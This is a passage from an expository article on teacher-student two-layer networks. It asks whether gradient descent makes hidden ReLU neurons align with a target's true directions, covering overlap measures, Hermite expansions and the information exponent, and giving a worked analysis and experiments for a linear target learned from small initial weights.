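# Do Gradient-Trained Networks Recover the True Directions of Their Target Function?

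## What it means for neurons to recover a target's directions

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds them up. A neuron's input weights form a vector with one entry per input, so each hidden neuron has a direction in input space. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, which changes the neurons' directions.

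Some functions depend on only a few directions of their input. For example, a function of a thousand variables may change only when one or two particular combinations of them change. An experimenter who has chosen those directions can train a network on the function's values alone, then check whether the hidden neurons point along them. Physicists and learning theorists have run versions of this check since the 1990s. Their results differ, partly because they used different networks and partly because they defined success differently.

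### The teacher-student experiment

A two-layer network with $K$ hidden neurons computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $w_j$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$, $a_j$ is its output weight and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The number $K$ is the width. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero.

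The labels come from a second network of the same form, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i^*\,\sigma(v_i\cdot x).$$

The unit vectors $v_i$ are the teacher directions, or true features. The student, which is the network being trained, receives inputs and the teacher's outputs but never the $v_i$. A student is overparameterized if it is wider than the teacher ($K>M$). Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) point out in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that practitioners usually use the word to mean having more parameters than data points. Comparing widths makes sense here because the teacher makes the target's complexity known.

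The standard choice of inputs is Gaussian:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),$$

meaning that the $d$ coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. This cloud of points looks the same from every side. The inputs therefore contain no hint of the teacher's directions, and whatever the student finds out about them it must get from the labels. Real data are rarely like this, which is a reason for care in carrying results over.

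Training lowers the squared error. Its average over all possible inputs is the population loss,

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big].$$

Much of the theory studies this quantity directly, as if data were unlimited. A common compromise is online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

### Fitting, finding the subspace, finding the directions

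A student fits the function when $L$ is close to zero. It recovers the subspace when its weight vectors lie in the span of the teacher directions, a space of at most $M$ dimensions inside the $d$-dimensional input space. It recovers the directions when each active neuron points along a single $v_i$ and every $v_i$ has at least one neuron pointing along it.

Recovering the target's exact directions, rather than only the subspace they span, reduces the number of neurons needed to reach a small error. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, observe that most earlier analyses used a few early gradient steps to find the subspace, then froze the hidden layer and fit only the output weights. Neurons scattered at random through an $r$-dimensional subspace can approximate the target, but reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(r)}$ of them. Zhou and Ge prove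 that continuing to train both layers, with a suitable schedule of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), can bring the neurons onto the exact directions. The width this requires depends on the teacher network but not on $\varepsilon$.

A student can reach the three out of order. A very wide network with large initial weights can fit the labels while its neurons barely move from their random starting positions, without finding even the subspace. A student whose neurons all point in the right directions still has the wrong function if its output weights are wrong.

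A student can also find only part of the subspace. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the target $z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two coordinates of the input. The hidden layer is trained with a few large steps, each on a fresh batch of size proportional to $d$. The first step turns the neurons toward the diagonal $z_1+z_2$, midway between the two coordinate axes, and no finite number of further steps adds the other diagonal, $z_1-z_2$. If the target is instead $z_1+z_2+z_1^2-z_2^2$, the second step finds the missing direction.

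### Overlaps and angles

Two matrices of inner products describe the geometry. $R$ holds the student-teacher overlaps, $R_{ji}=w_j\cdot v_i$, and $Q$ holds the student-student overlaps, $Q_{jl}=w_j\cdot w_l$. A third matrix, $T_{ih}=v_i\cdot v_h$, holds the teacher-teacher overlaps, which are fixed. The overlap of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A large entry in $R$ means that a student neuron has turned toward a teacher neuron. A normalized off-diagonal entry of $Q$ near 1 means that two student neurons duplicate each other.

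With Gaussian inputs, the sums $w_j\cdot x$ and $v_i\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by $Q$, $R$ and $T$, so the population loss depends on the weights only through these overlaps, whatever the input dimension. In 1995, Saad and Solla used this to describe training with a short list of equations for the overlaps instead of tracking many thousands of weights. Huang and colleagues use the same reduction to map where ReLU student networks get stuck.

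From $R$ one can read off the angle between a student neuron and its nearest teacher,

$$\theta_j=\min_i\ \arccos\!\left(\frac{w_j\cdot v_i}{\|w_j\|}\right).$$

For subspace recovery the natural measure is the one that Dandi and colleagues use: project $w_j$ onto the span of the teacher directions and ask what share of its length survives. The measures can disagree badly. Take two perpendicular teacher directions in 1,000 dimensions and a student neuron of unit length:

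| Student neuron | Overlaps with $v_1$ and $v_2$ | Share of length in the subspace | Angle to nearest teacher | Same angle, sign ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about ±0.03 each | about 0.04 | about 88° | about 88° |
| Halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 45° | 45° |
| In the plane, 10° from $v_1$ | 0.98 and 0.17 | 1 | 10° | 10° |
| Opposite to $v_1$ | −1 and 0 | 1 | 90° | 0° |

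For a single teacher direction, *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines two levels of recovery. Weak recovery means that the overlap exceeds some fixed positive number with probability approaching 1 as the dimension $d$ grows. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. Even weak recovery is hard to achieve by chance, because a random unit vector has an overlap of only about $d^{-1/2}$, and the probability that its overlap exceeds a fixed positive number is exponentially small in $d$.

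A student can partly recover the teacher's direction and then stop improving. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the mismatch between the student's and teacher's activation functions makes the loss $-m^2+m^4$ plus a constant, where $m$ is the overlap. The loss has its minimum at $m=1/\sqrt2$, where the student's direction is 45 degrees from the teacher's. Training reaches this point quickly and stays there for a very long time.

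### What a fair comparison has to ignore

A measure of recovery should not penalize changes to a student that leave its function unchanged, such as swapping two hidden neurons along with their output weights. Because student neuron 1 need not match teacher neuron 1, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, search over all one-to-one pairings of student and teacher neurons and report the one with the largest total overlap. One version of their measure keeps the signs of the overlaps, and another squares the overlaps so that only their size counts.

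Pairing student and teacher neurons one-to-one suits a student with the same width as the teacher. In a wider student, several neurons may share a teacher direction, so it is more natural to assign each neuron to its nearest teacher direction. One then has to check separately that every teacher direction is covered, since ten neurons perfectly aligned with $v_1$ do not recover $v_2$.

Neurons should be compared with the target's directions as unit vectors, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by any $c>0$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. How the scale is divided between the layers can still affect training. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) compares two student networks that start with the same function but divide the scale differently. All the neurons in one student turn to the single teacher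 direction together, while in the other, one neuron aligns with it and the coefficients of seven others shrink toward zero with their directions still far from the teacher's. Those seven contribute almost nothing to the output, which is why the definition of direction recovery is limited to active neurons.

Sign is harder to handle because the right convention depends on the activation function. With $\sigma(z)=|z|$, the vectors $w$ and $-w$ give the same neuron, so ignoring sign is correct. With ReLU, they give different neurons that respond to opposite halves of the input space.

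### A perfect fit with every neuron in the wrong place

The sign question leads to the simplest case in which a student has zero loss and no neuron along any teacher direction. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, start from an identity that holds for every number $z$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z.$$

Now let the teacher be a sum of ReLU neurons with output weights of 1, and build a student by reversing every teacher neuron, $w_i=-v_i$. By the identity, the two functions differ by

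$$f(x)-f^*(x)=-\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)\cdot x.$$

If the teacher directions add up to zero, the difference vanishes for every input.

Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. Suppose the first teacher neuron is $v_1=(1,0)$ and both networks receive the input $(1,0)$. The teacher's three weighted sums are 1, −½ and −½, so after the ReLU it outputs 1. The student's sums are −1, ½ and ½, so it also outputs 1. The two networks agree on every input in the plane, and in any larger input space that contains it.

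Each student neuron sits midway between two teacher neurons, 60 degrees from each, so its highest cosine with any teacher neuron is 0.5. It also points exactly opposite the third teacher neuron, with a cosine of −1. A measure that ignores sign therefore gives this student a perfect score of 1, while the signed measure shows that no student neuron matches a teacher neuron. The matrix $Q$ does not reveal the mismatch, because the angles between the reversed neurons are the same as those between the teacher neurons. Further training will not correct it, because the loss and its gradient are already zero.

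With fixed positive output weights, a student with every neuron reversed can fit the teacher only if the teacher's directions cancel. For $M$ perpendicular teacher neurons, the fully reversed student has a population loss of $M/2$, which is far from a fit. If the student can also add a linear term $\beta\cdot x$ to its output, as the student of Zhou and Ge does, then $\beta=\sum_i v_i$ corrects the difference for any teacher, and the labels no longer determine the sign of the neurons. Measuring angles up to sign, as Zhou and Ge do, is therefore right for their network but would be misleading for a plain ReLU student.

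There are other ways to fit the target perfectly without alignment. For example, two neurons with the same direction and opposite output weights cancel each other, so they can point anywhere. Zhou, Ge and Jin rule out both this case and the previous one by using absolute-value neurons with non-negative output weights. They prove that, in this setting, zero loss requires every student neuron with nonzero weights to match a teacher direction, up to sign. Whether a perfect fit implies alignment therefore depends on the architecture, and should be settled before analyzing gradient descent.

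### The Hermite expansion

A more systematic way to see what the labels reveal is to split the activation function into pieces of rising degree. The Hermite polynomials begin

$$1,\qquad z,\qquad z^2-1,\qquad z^3-3z,$$

and their defining property is that, for a standard normal $z$, the average product of any two different ones is zero. Write $h_k$ for the polynomial of degree $k$, rescaled so that its average square is 1. Any reasonable activation function is then a sum

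$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{k\ge 0} c_k\,h_k(z),\qquad c_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)\,h_k(z)].$$

For example, $z^3$ equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$, so it has a part of degree 3 and a part of degree 1. The function $|z|$ has only parts of even degree. ReLU is half of $|z|$ plus half of $z$, so its only part of odd degree is the one of degree 1. Its coefficients at degrees 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.28.

The expansion is useful because of what happens to two neurons with unit weight vectors and overlap $m$. The average product of their degree-$k$ parts is $c_k^2m^k$, and parts of different degree do not interact. For unit weight vectors the population loss therefore separates by degree:

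$$L=\frac12\sum_{k\ge0}c_k^2\Big[\sum_{j,l}a_ja_l\,Q_{jl}^{\,k}-2\sum_{j,i}a_ja_i^*R_{ji}^{\,k}+\sum_{i,h}a_i^*a_h^*T_{ih}^{\,k}\Big].$$

At degree 1, the bracket is the squared distance between $\sum_j a_jw_j$ and $\sum_i a_i^*v_i$. A student can make it zero by matching the two sums, even if its individual neurons point almost anywhere. Degree 2 constrains the neurons more, but they can still rotate among themselves in certain ways. Identifying individual neurons generally requires higher degrees.

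In the 120-degree example, reversing every neuron replaces $R$ by $-T$, which changes nothing at even degrees and flips the sign of the middle term at odd ones. The only odd degree in ReLU is 1, where the entries of $T$ sum to zero, so the sign change has no effect. The reversal would be detectable with an activation function that has a degree-3 part, because the cubes of those entries sum to 2.25.

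### The information exponent

For one student neuron and one teacher neuron with the same activation function, the formula simplifies to $L=\sum_k c_k^2(1-m^k)$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $m$ determines how strongly training pulls the student toward the teacher. Near $m=0$, the slope of the degree-$k$ term is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. In 10,000 dimensions, a random start has $m$ around 0.01, so this factor is 1 for the degree-1 term, 0.01 for the degree-2 term, and 0.0001 for the degree-3 term. Early progress therefore depends on the lowest degree present.

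Ben Arous and colleagues named that degree, not counting zero, the information exponent. It is 1 for $z$, $z^3$ and ReLU, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, and 3 for $z^3-3z$. As the two cubics show, a small change to a formula can change the exponent. They prove that online gradient descent needs on the order of $d$ examples when the exponent is 1, $d\log d$ when it is 2, and $d^{k-1}$ when it is $k\ge3$, up to logarithmic factors. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, $z^3$ needs a thousand examples and $z^3-3z$ needs a million.

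For exponents of 2 and above, nearly all of this data goes into escaping the region of tiny overlap. Once the overlap is appreciable, a number of examples proportional to $d$ finishes the job whatever the exponent. (The theorems assume a start on the teacher's side. With an odd exponent, a neuron that begins on the wrong side drifts toward overlap zero instead.)

The exponent measures how long a student takes to find some direction, but not whether several neurons will end up on separate directions. For example, a purely linear target has an exponent of 1, the easiest value, yet contains no information about individual neurons.

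### Why it matters to people who interpret neurons

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network by what its parts respond to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that they use the word "feature" for several things, including a single neuron, a direction in activation space and an element of a learned dictionary. Single neurons in language models have proved hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found that random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were much harder to interpret than random elements of a dictionary fitted to the model's activations. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

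Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether such a neuron mixes true features or the researcher has the wrong idea of what the features are. With a teacher network, the true features are known. In a related setting with known hidden variables, Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, trained networks that all recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only those with sparse variables and non-negative activations ended up with one neuron for each variable. Every network would have passed a test of whether the information was present, including the ones whose individual neurons were mixtures.

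A neuron's weights can also align with a target direction without the neuron responding selectively to it. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks on data from 25 clusters, each with its own relevant direction, and called a neuron specialized if its weights had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane belonging to one cluster. With ReLU, 16 percent of active neurons were specialized, and about two thirds of those were selective, meaning that they drew most of their activation energy from their own cluster. With GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, 78 percent were specialized, but fewer than half of those were selective. The 0.9 threshold is also looser than it sounds, since it allows angles up to 26 degrees.

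*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that a student neuron can seem to match a teacher neuron without reproducing its effect. One student neuron appeared to detect the same thing as a teacher neuron, an opening parenthesis before a citation, and their activity correlated at 0.39. But the student neuron's contribution along the teacher neuron's output direction had the wrong sign, and no neuron in the student had a weight alignment above 0.256 with the teacher neuron. The student reproduced the teacher neuron's effect largely through other neurons, including one for em-dashes, one for commas and line breaks, and one for digits, each only weakly aligned with the teacher neuron.

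## A linear target learned by a ReLU network

The simplest target depends on a single direction: $f^*(x)=\beta\,v\cdot x$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\beta>0$ sets the slope. Ordinary least squares recovers it at once, so nobody needs a neural network to learn it. It is still a good test of direction recovery, because a ReLU network can represent it in many different ways. By the same identity as in the 120-degree example,

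$$\beta\,v\cdot x=\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x),$$

so the target is also a teacher network with two neurons, which point along $v$ and $-v$ and have output weights $\beta$ and $-\beta$.

In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) study whether a student's neurons end up along these two directions. Their student can have any width of two or more, and both layers train at the same time, without weight decay or any other penalty. They show that many exact fits have neurons far from $\pm v$, but that training from small initial weights brings every neuron close to $v$ or $-v$.

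### What an exact fit requires at each width

ReLU is half of $z$ plus half of $|z|$, so the student's output splits into a linear part and a part made of absolute values:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_j a_jw_j\Big)\cdot x+\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\,|w_j\cdot x|.$$

The population loss splits in the same way, just as it separates by degree in the Hermite expansion. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, derive the split for general ReLU teachers. For the linear target it becomes

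$$L=\tfrac18\Big\|\sum_j a_jw_j-2\beta v\Big\|^2+\tfrac18\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j|w_j\cdot x|\Big)^2\Big].$$

An exact fit makes both terms zero. The first is zero when the input weight vectors, multiplied by their output weights, sum to $2\beta v$. The second is zero when the absolute values cancel. Each function $|w_j\cdot x|$ has a crease where $w_j\cdot x=0$, and functions with creases in different places cannot cancel each other. So for each line through the origin, the positive and negative contributions must balance among the neurons whose weight vectors lie on that line, whichever way they point along it.

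A neuron's contribution has size $p_j=|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, which Tsikouras and colleagues call its effective mass. (They also divide the network's output by $\sqrt K$. That only changes the units of the masses and the learning rate, so the formulas here leave it out.)

These two conditions settle what a fit implies at each width:

- **Width 2.** Both neurons must lie on one line, with opposite output signs and equal masses. The linear condition then puts them at $v$ and $-v$, with mass $\beta$ each. Every exact fit is aligned.
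- **Width 3.** Any occupied line needs at least two neurons, so all three share a line, which must be the teacher's. One of them can still sit at the wrong end. For example, a neuron along $-v$ with output weight $+q$ does no harm if the negative neuron there has mass $\beta+q$ to cancel it.
- **Width 4 and above.** The neurons can occupy two or more lines, and none of these has to be the teacher's.

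### A perfect fit with every neuron 60 degrees off

A pair of neurons with opposite directions $u$ and $-u$, equal masses $p$ and opposite output signs computes $p\,u\cdot x$, which is linear in $x$ for any direction $u$. Two such pairs can therefore represent the target if their vectors $p\,u$ add up to the target's vector.

Take a unit vector $e$ perpendicular to $v$, and place one pair on each of the lines

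$$u_\pm=\tfrac12\,v\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,e,$$

which lie 60 degrees to either side of $v$. Since $u_++u_-=v$, giving all four neurons mass $\beta$ produces exactly $\beta\,v\cdot x$. With $\beta=1$, $v=(1,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$, the two positive neurons output ½ each and the negative ones are off, for a total of 1. With the input $(0,1)$, one positive and one negative neuron each have activation 0.87 and cancel, for a total of 0. The target gives the same two values.

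Every neuron in this student is at least 60 degrees from both $v$ and $-v$. The student does not recover even the subspace, which here is the line through $v$, because each weight vector's component along that line is only half the vector's length. The same construction works at any angle $\gamma$ below 90 degrees if each mass is $\beta/(2\cos\gamma)$, and splitting neurons into copies extends it to every larger width. As in the 120-degree example, the gradient is zero for every training example, so training does not change any of these students.

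The unaligned students do differ from aligned ones in total mass. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle between neuron $j$ and its own teacher direction, meaning $v$ if its output weight is positive and $-v$ if it is negative. Taking the inner product of the linear condition with $v$ gives $\sum_j p_j\cos\theta_j=2\beta$, and therefore

$$\sum_j p_j=2\beta+\sum_j p_j(1-\cos\theta_j).$$

The total mass of an exact fit is at least $2\beta$, and it equals $2\beta$ only if every active neuron lies along its own teacher direction. The 60-degree student has total mass $4\beta$, twice this bound, because its components along $e$ add mass but cancel in the output.

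The sum of all squared weights has a similar minimum, $4\beta$, which a student reaches when it is aligned and each neuron has $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so a preference for aligned fits would be unsurprising if training used weight decay. Tsikouras and colleagues train without it, so any preference must come from the path that training takes.

### The gradient outer product misses the difference

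A popular way to find out which features a network has learned is to look at how its output changes with the input. The expected gradient outer product is the matrix

$$G_f=\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

whose leading eigenvectors are the input directions along which the function varies most. Averaging over a dataset instead of the whole input distribution gives the average gradient outer product.

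Any student that fits the linear target exactly has the gradient $\beta v$ at almost every input, so its matrix is $\beta^2vv^{\mathsf T}$. The aligned student and the 60-degree student therefore have the same matrix. The method finds the target's direction perfectly in both cases, but the matrix contains no information about the neurons' directions.

Comparing this matrix with the weights does distinguish the two students. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) study the neural feature ansatz, an empirical rule that a trained network's neural feature matrix, $W^{\mathsf T}W=\sum_jw_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$, is roughly proportional to its average gradient outer product. They measure agreement by the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is 1 if they are proportional. In one of their examples, a network learning a sum of products of five coordinates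 reached 0.93.

For an aligned student of the linear target the similarity is exactly 1. For the 60-degree student with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$, the neural feature matrix is

$$W^{\mathsf T}W=\beta\,vv^{\mathsf T}+3\beta\,ee^{\mathsf T},$$

and the similarity is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The leading direction of the weights is $e$, along which the function does not change at all. An analyst who read the feature off the weights would get a direction perpendicular to the right one.

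The ansatz therefore does not hold for exact fits in general, and where it does hold, training must be the reason. This is compatible with the conclusion of Beaglehole and colleagues, who attribute the agreement to the changes that training makes to the weights. These changes dominate the final weights when the initial weights are small. For targets with several directions, even perfect agreement would not show that the network had recovered them, because rotating two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length within their plane leaves $W^{\mathsf T}W$ unchanged.

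### Why small initial weights lead to aligned neurons

If all the weights start out tiny, the student's output is close to zero and its error is nearly the whole target. For small steps, gradient descent on the population loss then changes the input weights of neuron $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}\approx a_j\,\beta\;\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\big].$$

The indicator at the end is the neuron's gate: it is 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. One might expect the gate to favor neurons that already point the right way. But the expression $(v\cdot x)\,x$ has the same value at $x$ and at $-x$, and the gate is open for exactly one of the two. Averaging over the open half therefore gives half the average over all inputs, which is $\frac12v$, whatever direction $w_j$ has. The same reasoning applies to the output weight, so

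$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,a_j\,v,\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,v\cdot w_j.$$

The pull on a neuron at right angles to the teacher direction $v$ is the same as on one that is almost aligned with it. Neurons with positive output weights move toward $v$ and the others toward $-v$.

Now let $A$ be the size of a neuron's output weight and $B$ the component of its input weights along its own teacher direction. Each grows in proportion to the other: $A'=\frac\beta2B$ and $B'=\frac\beta2A$. Half their sum and half their difference evolve independently,

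$$G=\frac{A+B}{2}\ \text{ grows like } e^{\beta t/2},\qquad H=\frac{A-B}{2}\ \text{ decays like } e^{-\beta t/2}.$$

The gradient does not change the component of $w_j$ perpendicular to $v$, so that component keeps its initial length. The neuron changes direction because $B$ becomes large while the perpendicular component stays small.

For example, suppose three neurons have positive output weights and $|a_j|=\|w_j\|=r$, and the growing mode $G$ increases a hundredfold. The last column gives each neuron's share, assuming no other neurons have positive output weights.

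| Initial angle to $v$ | Initial $G$ | Angle after growth | Share of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.75 $r$ | 0.7° | 64% |
| 90° | 0.50 $r$ | 1.1° | 29% |
| 120° | 0.25 $r$ | 2.0° | 7% |

All three end up within two degrees of $v$. A neuron with equal layers that points exactly opposite $v$ would not, because it has $G=0$ and never grows. Tsikouras and colleagues assume in their proof that every neuron starts within 120 degrees of its own teacher direction. Random directions in high dimension almost always satisfy this, because they are nearly perpendicular to $v$.

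The calculation also shows how small the initial weights must be. When $G$ grows a hundredfold, the mass of a neuron grows ten-thousandfold, because it is a product of two weights. The student's output must still be negligible at that point, or the approximation fails before the neurons have finished turning. In the theorem, for target accuracy $\varepsilon$, the total mass starts at about $\varepsilon^4\beta$ and reaches about $\varepsilon^2\beta$ by the time the angles have shrunk to order $\varepsilon$.

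### Why growing does not undo the alignment

The neurons are now nearly aligned, but the student's output is still almost zero. As the output grows, the neurons begin to affect each other through the shared error. The total mass $P$ of the neurons with positive output weights approximately follows the logistic equation $P'=P(\beta-P)$, so it levels off at the correct value $\beta$. The total mass of the neurons with negative output weights follows the same equation.

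Tsikouras and colleagues have to show that the neurons do not drift apart in the meantime. The two groups hardly interact, since their neurons point in nearly opposite directions and few inputs activate neurons in both. Interaction within a group helps, because if the whole group leans to one side, its output gains a component that the target lacks, and the resulting error pushes the neurons back. The teacher's pull also keeps them aligned while $P$ is below about half of $\beta$. The pull then fades, and can reverse slightly if $P$ overshoots, but too little time remains for the drift to add up.

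The resulting theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent that uses a constant learning rate and picks one example at a time from a fixed dataset. With high probability, every neuron comes within a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of its own teacher direction and stays there until the student fits the target to within a constant times $\beta\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the dataset must contain roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the number of steps grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^3$.

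It matters that the neurons turn before the student fits, because a small loss exerts little pressure on the angles. Tsikouras and colleagues calculate the loss for a student in which two positive neurons share the work, one tilted by an angle $t$ to each side of $v$. It is

$$L=\beta^2\Big(\frac{t^3}{6\pi}+\frac{t^4}{16}+\dots\Big).$$

Tilts that balance each other barely affect the loss. At a tilt of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the loss is about $0.00006\,\beta^2$, compared with $0.5\,\beta^2$ for a student that outputs zero.

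### How initialization sets each neuron's share

Alignment leaves one thing open. The positive neurons must have total mass $\beta$, but any division of it among them gives the same function. The initial weights decide the division. By the end of the turning stage a neuron's mass is proportional to the square of its initial $G$, and afterwards all neurons in the group grow at nearly the same rate. The predicted share of neuron $j$ is therefore

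$$\lambda_j=\frac{(G_j^0)^2}{\sum_i (G_i^0)^2},$$

with the sum running over neurons whose output weights have the same sign. This is where the last column of the table above comes from: the initial values of $G$ are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the masses end up in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1.

The 64 percent neuron and the 7 percent neuron compute the same feature, and they differ only because one happened to start closer to $v$. To someone reading the trained network, however, the 64 percent neuron would look far more important.

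### What the experiments found

Tsikouras and colleagues tested both predictions on datasets of 2,000 Gaussian examples, training on one example per step. In a run with two input dimensions and 1,000 hidden neurons, the largest angle between any neuron and its own teacher direction first fell below 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) at step 3,540. It then fluctuated around that level before staying below it from step 4,340 until the student fit the teacher. The population loss did not fall below $10^{-6}$ until step 6,440.

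They moved to 20 input dimensions to test the shares, and trained 20 students at each of three widths. All neurons began with the same mass, so any differences in mass at the end developed during training.

| Width | Students that aligned and then fitted | Typical error of the predicted share | Correlation of predicted and observed log shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 4% | 0.97 |
| 16 | 20 of 20 | 9% | 0.95 |
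| 64 | 20 of 20 | 9% | 0.96 |

Guessing equal shares would typically have been off by 20 to 35 percent. At width 16, a learning rate ten times smaller and a dataset of 32,000 examples reduced the prediction's error to about 2 percent. This is consistent with the remaining error coming from the noise of single-example steps and the finite dataset.

### Two neurons, and four neurons at the usual scale

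At width two, a fit implies alignment, so the only question is whether training reaches a fit. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, prove that it does if the two output weights start with opposite signs and the initial weights are small enough. Their result is stronger than the one for wider students. The neurons converge to $\pm v$ exactly, at a geometric rate, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for any accuracy. The permitted initial scale also does not shrink as the required accuracy increases, although the constant in the proof, as written, is below $10^{-350}$, which is too small to be of practical use.

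The proof has to steer around points where training can stall. Suppose the positive neuron has grown to $2\beta v$ and the negative one, instead of turning to $-v$, has reached $\beta v$, counting each neuron's input weights times the size of its output weight. Together they compute

$$2\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)=\beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x).$$

This is correct on half of all inputs. On the other half, neither neuron is active, so the student outputs zero and those inputs contribute no gradient. The loss stays at $\beta^2/4$. Tinaz and colleagues show that there is a continuum of such points, and that none has a direction of downward curvature along which gradient descent could easily escape.

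In experiments at a standard initialization scale, students of width two got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. A student with two positive output weights cannot produce a negative output, so it cannot fit the target unless one weight changes sign.

With four neurons, the output weights rarely all share a sign, and students at the same scale typically did fit. But no single neuron lined up with $v$ or $-v$. Tinaz and colleagues got the two teacher directions exactly only by adding up the weight vectors of the positive neurons and, separately, those of the negative ones. The 60-degree student has the same property, since its two positive neurons add up to $\beta v$. Gradient descent therefore does find unaligned fits when the initial weights are of ordinary size.

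### How small is small enough

Tsikouras and colleagues varied the initial scale at width 16, training 20 students per setting for up to 30,000 steps. The table gives the scale as the total initial mass relative to $\beta$. A complete aligned fit has a total mass of $2\beta$.

| Initial total mass | Students with loss below $10^{-6}$ | Largest angle (median over students) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 $\beta$ | 20 of 20 | 0.2° |
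| 0.000009 $\beta$ | 20 of 20 | 0.3° |
| 0.0001 $\beta$ | 20 of 20 | 0.8° |
| 0.0009 $\beta$ | 20 of 20 | 2° |
| 0.01 $\beta$ | 0 of 20 | 6° |
| 0.09 $\beta$ | 0 of 20 | 17° |
| $\beta$ | 0 of 20 | 44° |

Each angle is from the moment the student reached the threshold, or from the end of training if it never did. The students in the lower rows might have fitted the target with more time, but their angles are still informative because alignment is steadily worse with larger initial outputs. With Xavier initialization, a common default, the median largest angle was 105 degrees, so in a typical student at least one neuron pointed away from its own teacher direction.

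The other assumptions mattered less. Students still aligned and fitted the target when every neuron started more than 120 degrees from its teacher direction. When both layers started with small but unrestricted Gaussian weights, all students fitted the target, but a neuron with a very small output weight could change sign. This typically affected one neuron per student, which carried less than 0.3 percent of the mass. The largest angle was then about 10 degrees, but the mass-weighted average stayed below half a degree.

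### Other inputs, noisy labels and longer training

The argument about the gate requires only that the inputs be symmetric, so it should hold for other symmetric distributions. Students trained on Laplace or uniform inputs did align just as reliably. Unequal variances cause more trouble because the early pull then points along $\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, instead of along $v$. When $v$ was a mixture of the directions with the largest and smallest variance, the neurons first moved toward $\Sigma v$ and later rotated toward $v$. When $v$ was the direction of smallest variance and the largest variance was ten times greater, no student fitted the target within 40,000 steps. Real data usually have very unequal variances, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice.

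The theorem covers training only up to the moment of fitting, and there is good reason not to extend it further when labels are noisy. Tsikouras and colleagues added label noise with a tenth of the signal's standard deviation and trained for 200,000 steps, about 25 times longer than a student needs to fit clean labels. The largest angle was still under 2 degrees at step 10,000. By the end it had grown to 25 degrees as the neurons turned to fit the noise, though their shares of the mass hardly changed.

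The linear target is also the only odd function (one with $f(-x)=-f(x)$) that a two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent. When Tsikouras and colleagues replaced it with the S-shaped curve $\tanh(3\,v\cdot x)/3$, the student networks could do little better than the best straight-line approximation. The early pull still points along $v$, and the formula still predicted the shares to within about 6 percent. But after 80,000 steps the largest angle was 11 degrees at width 4 and 24 degrees at width 64.

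## Two ReLU teacher neurons learned by two students

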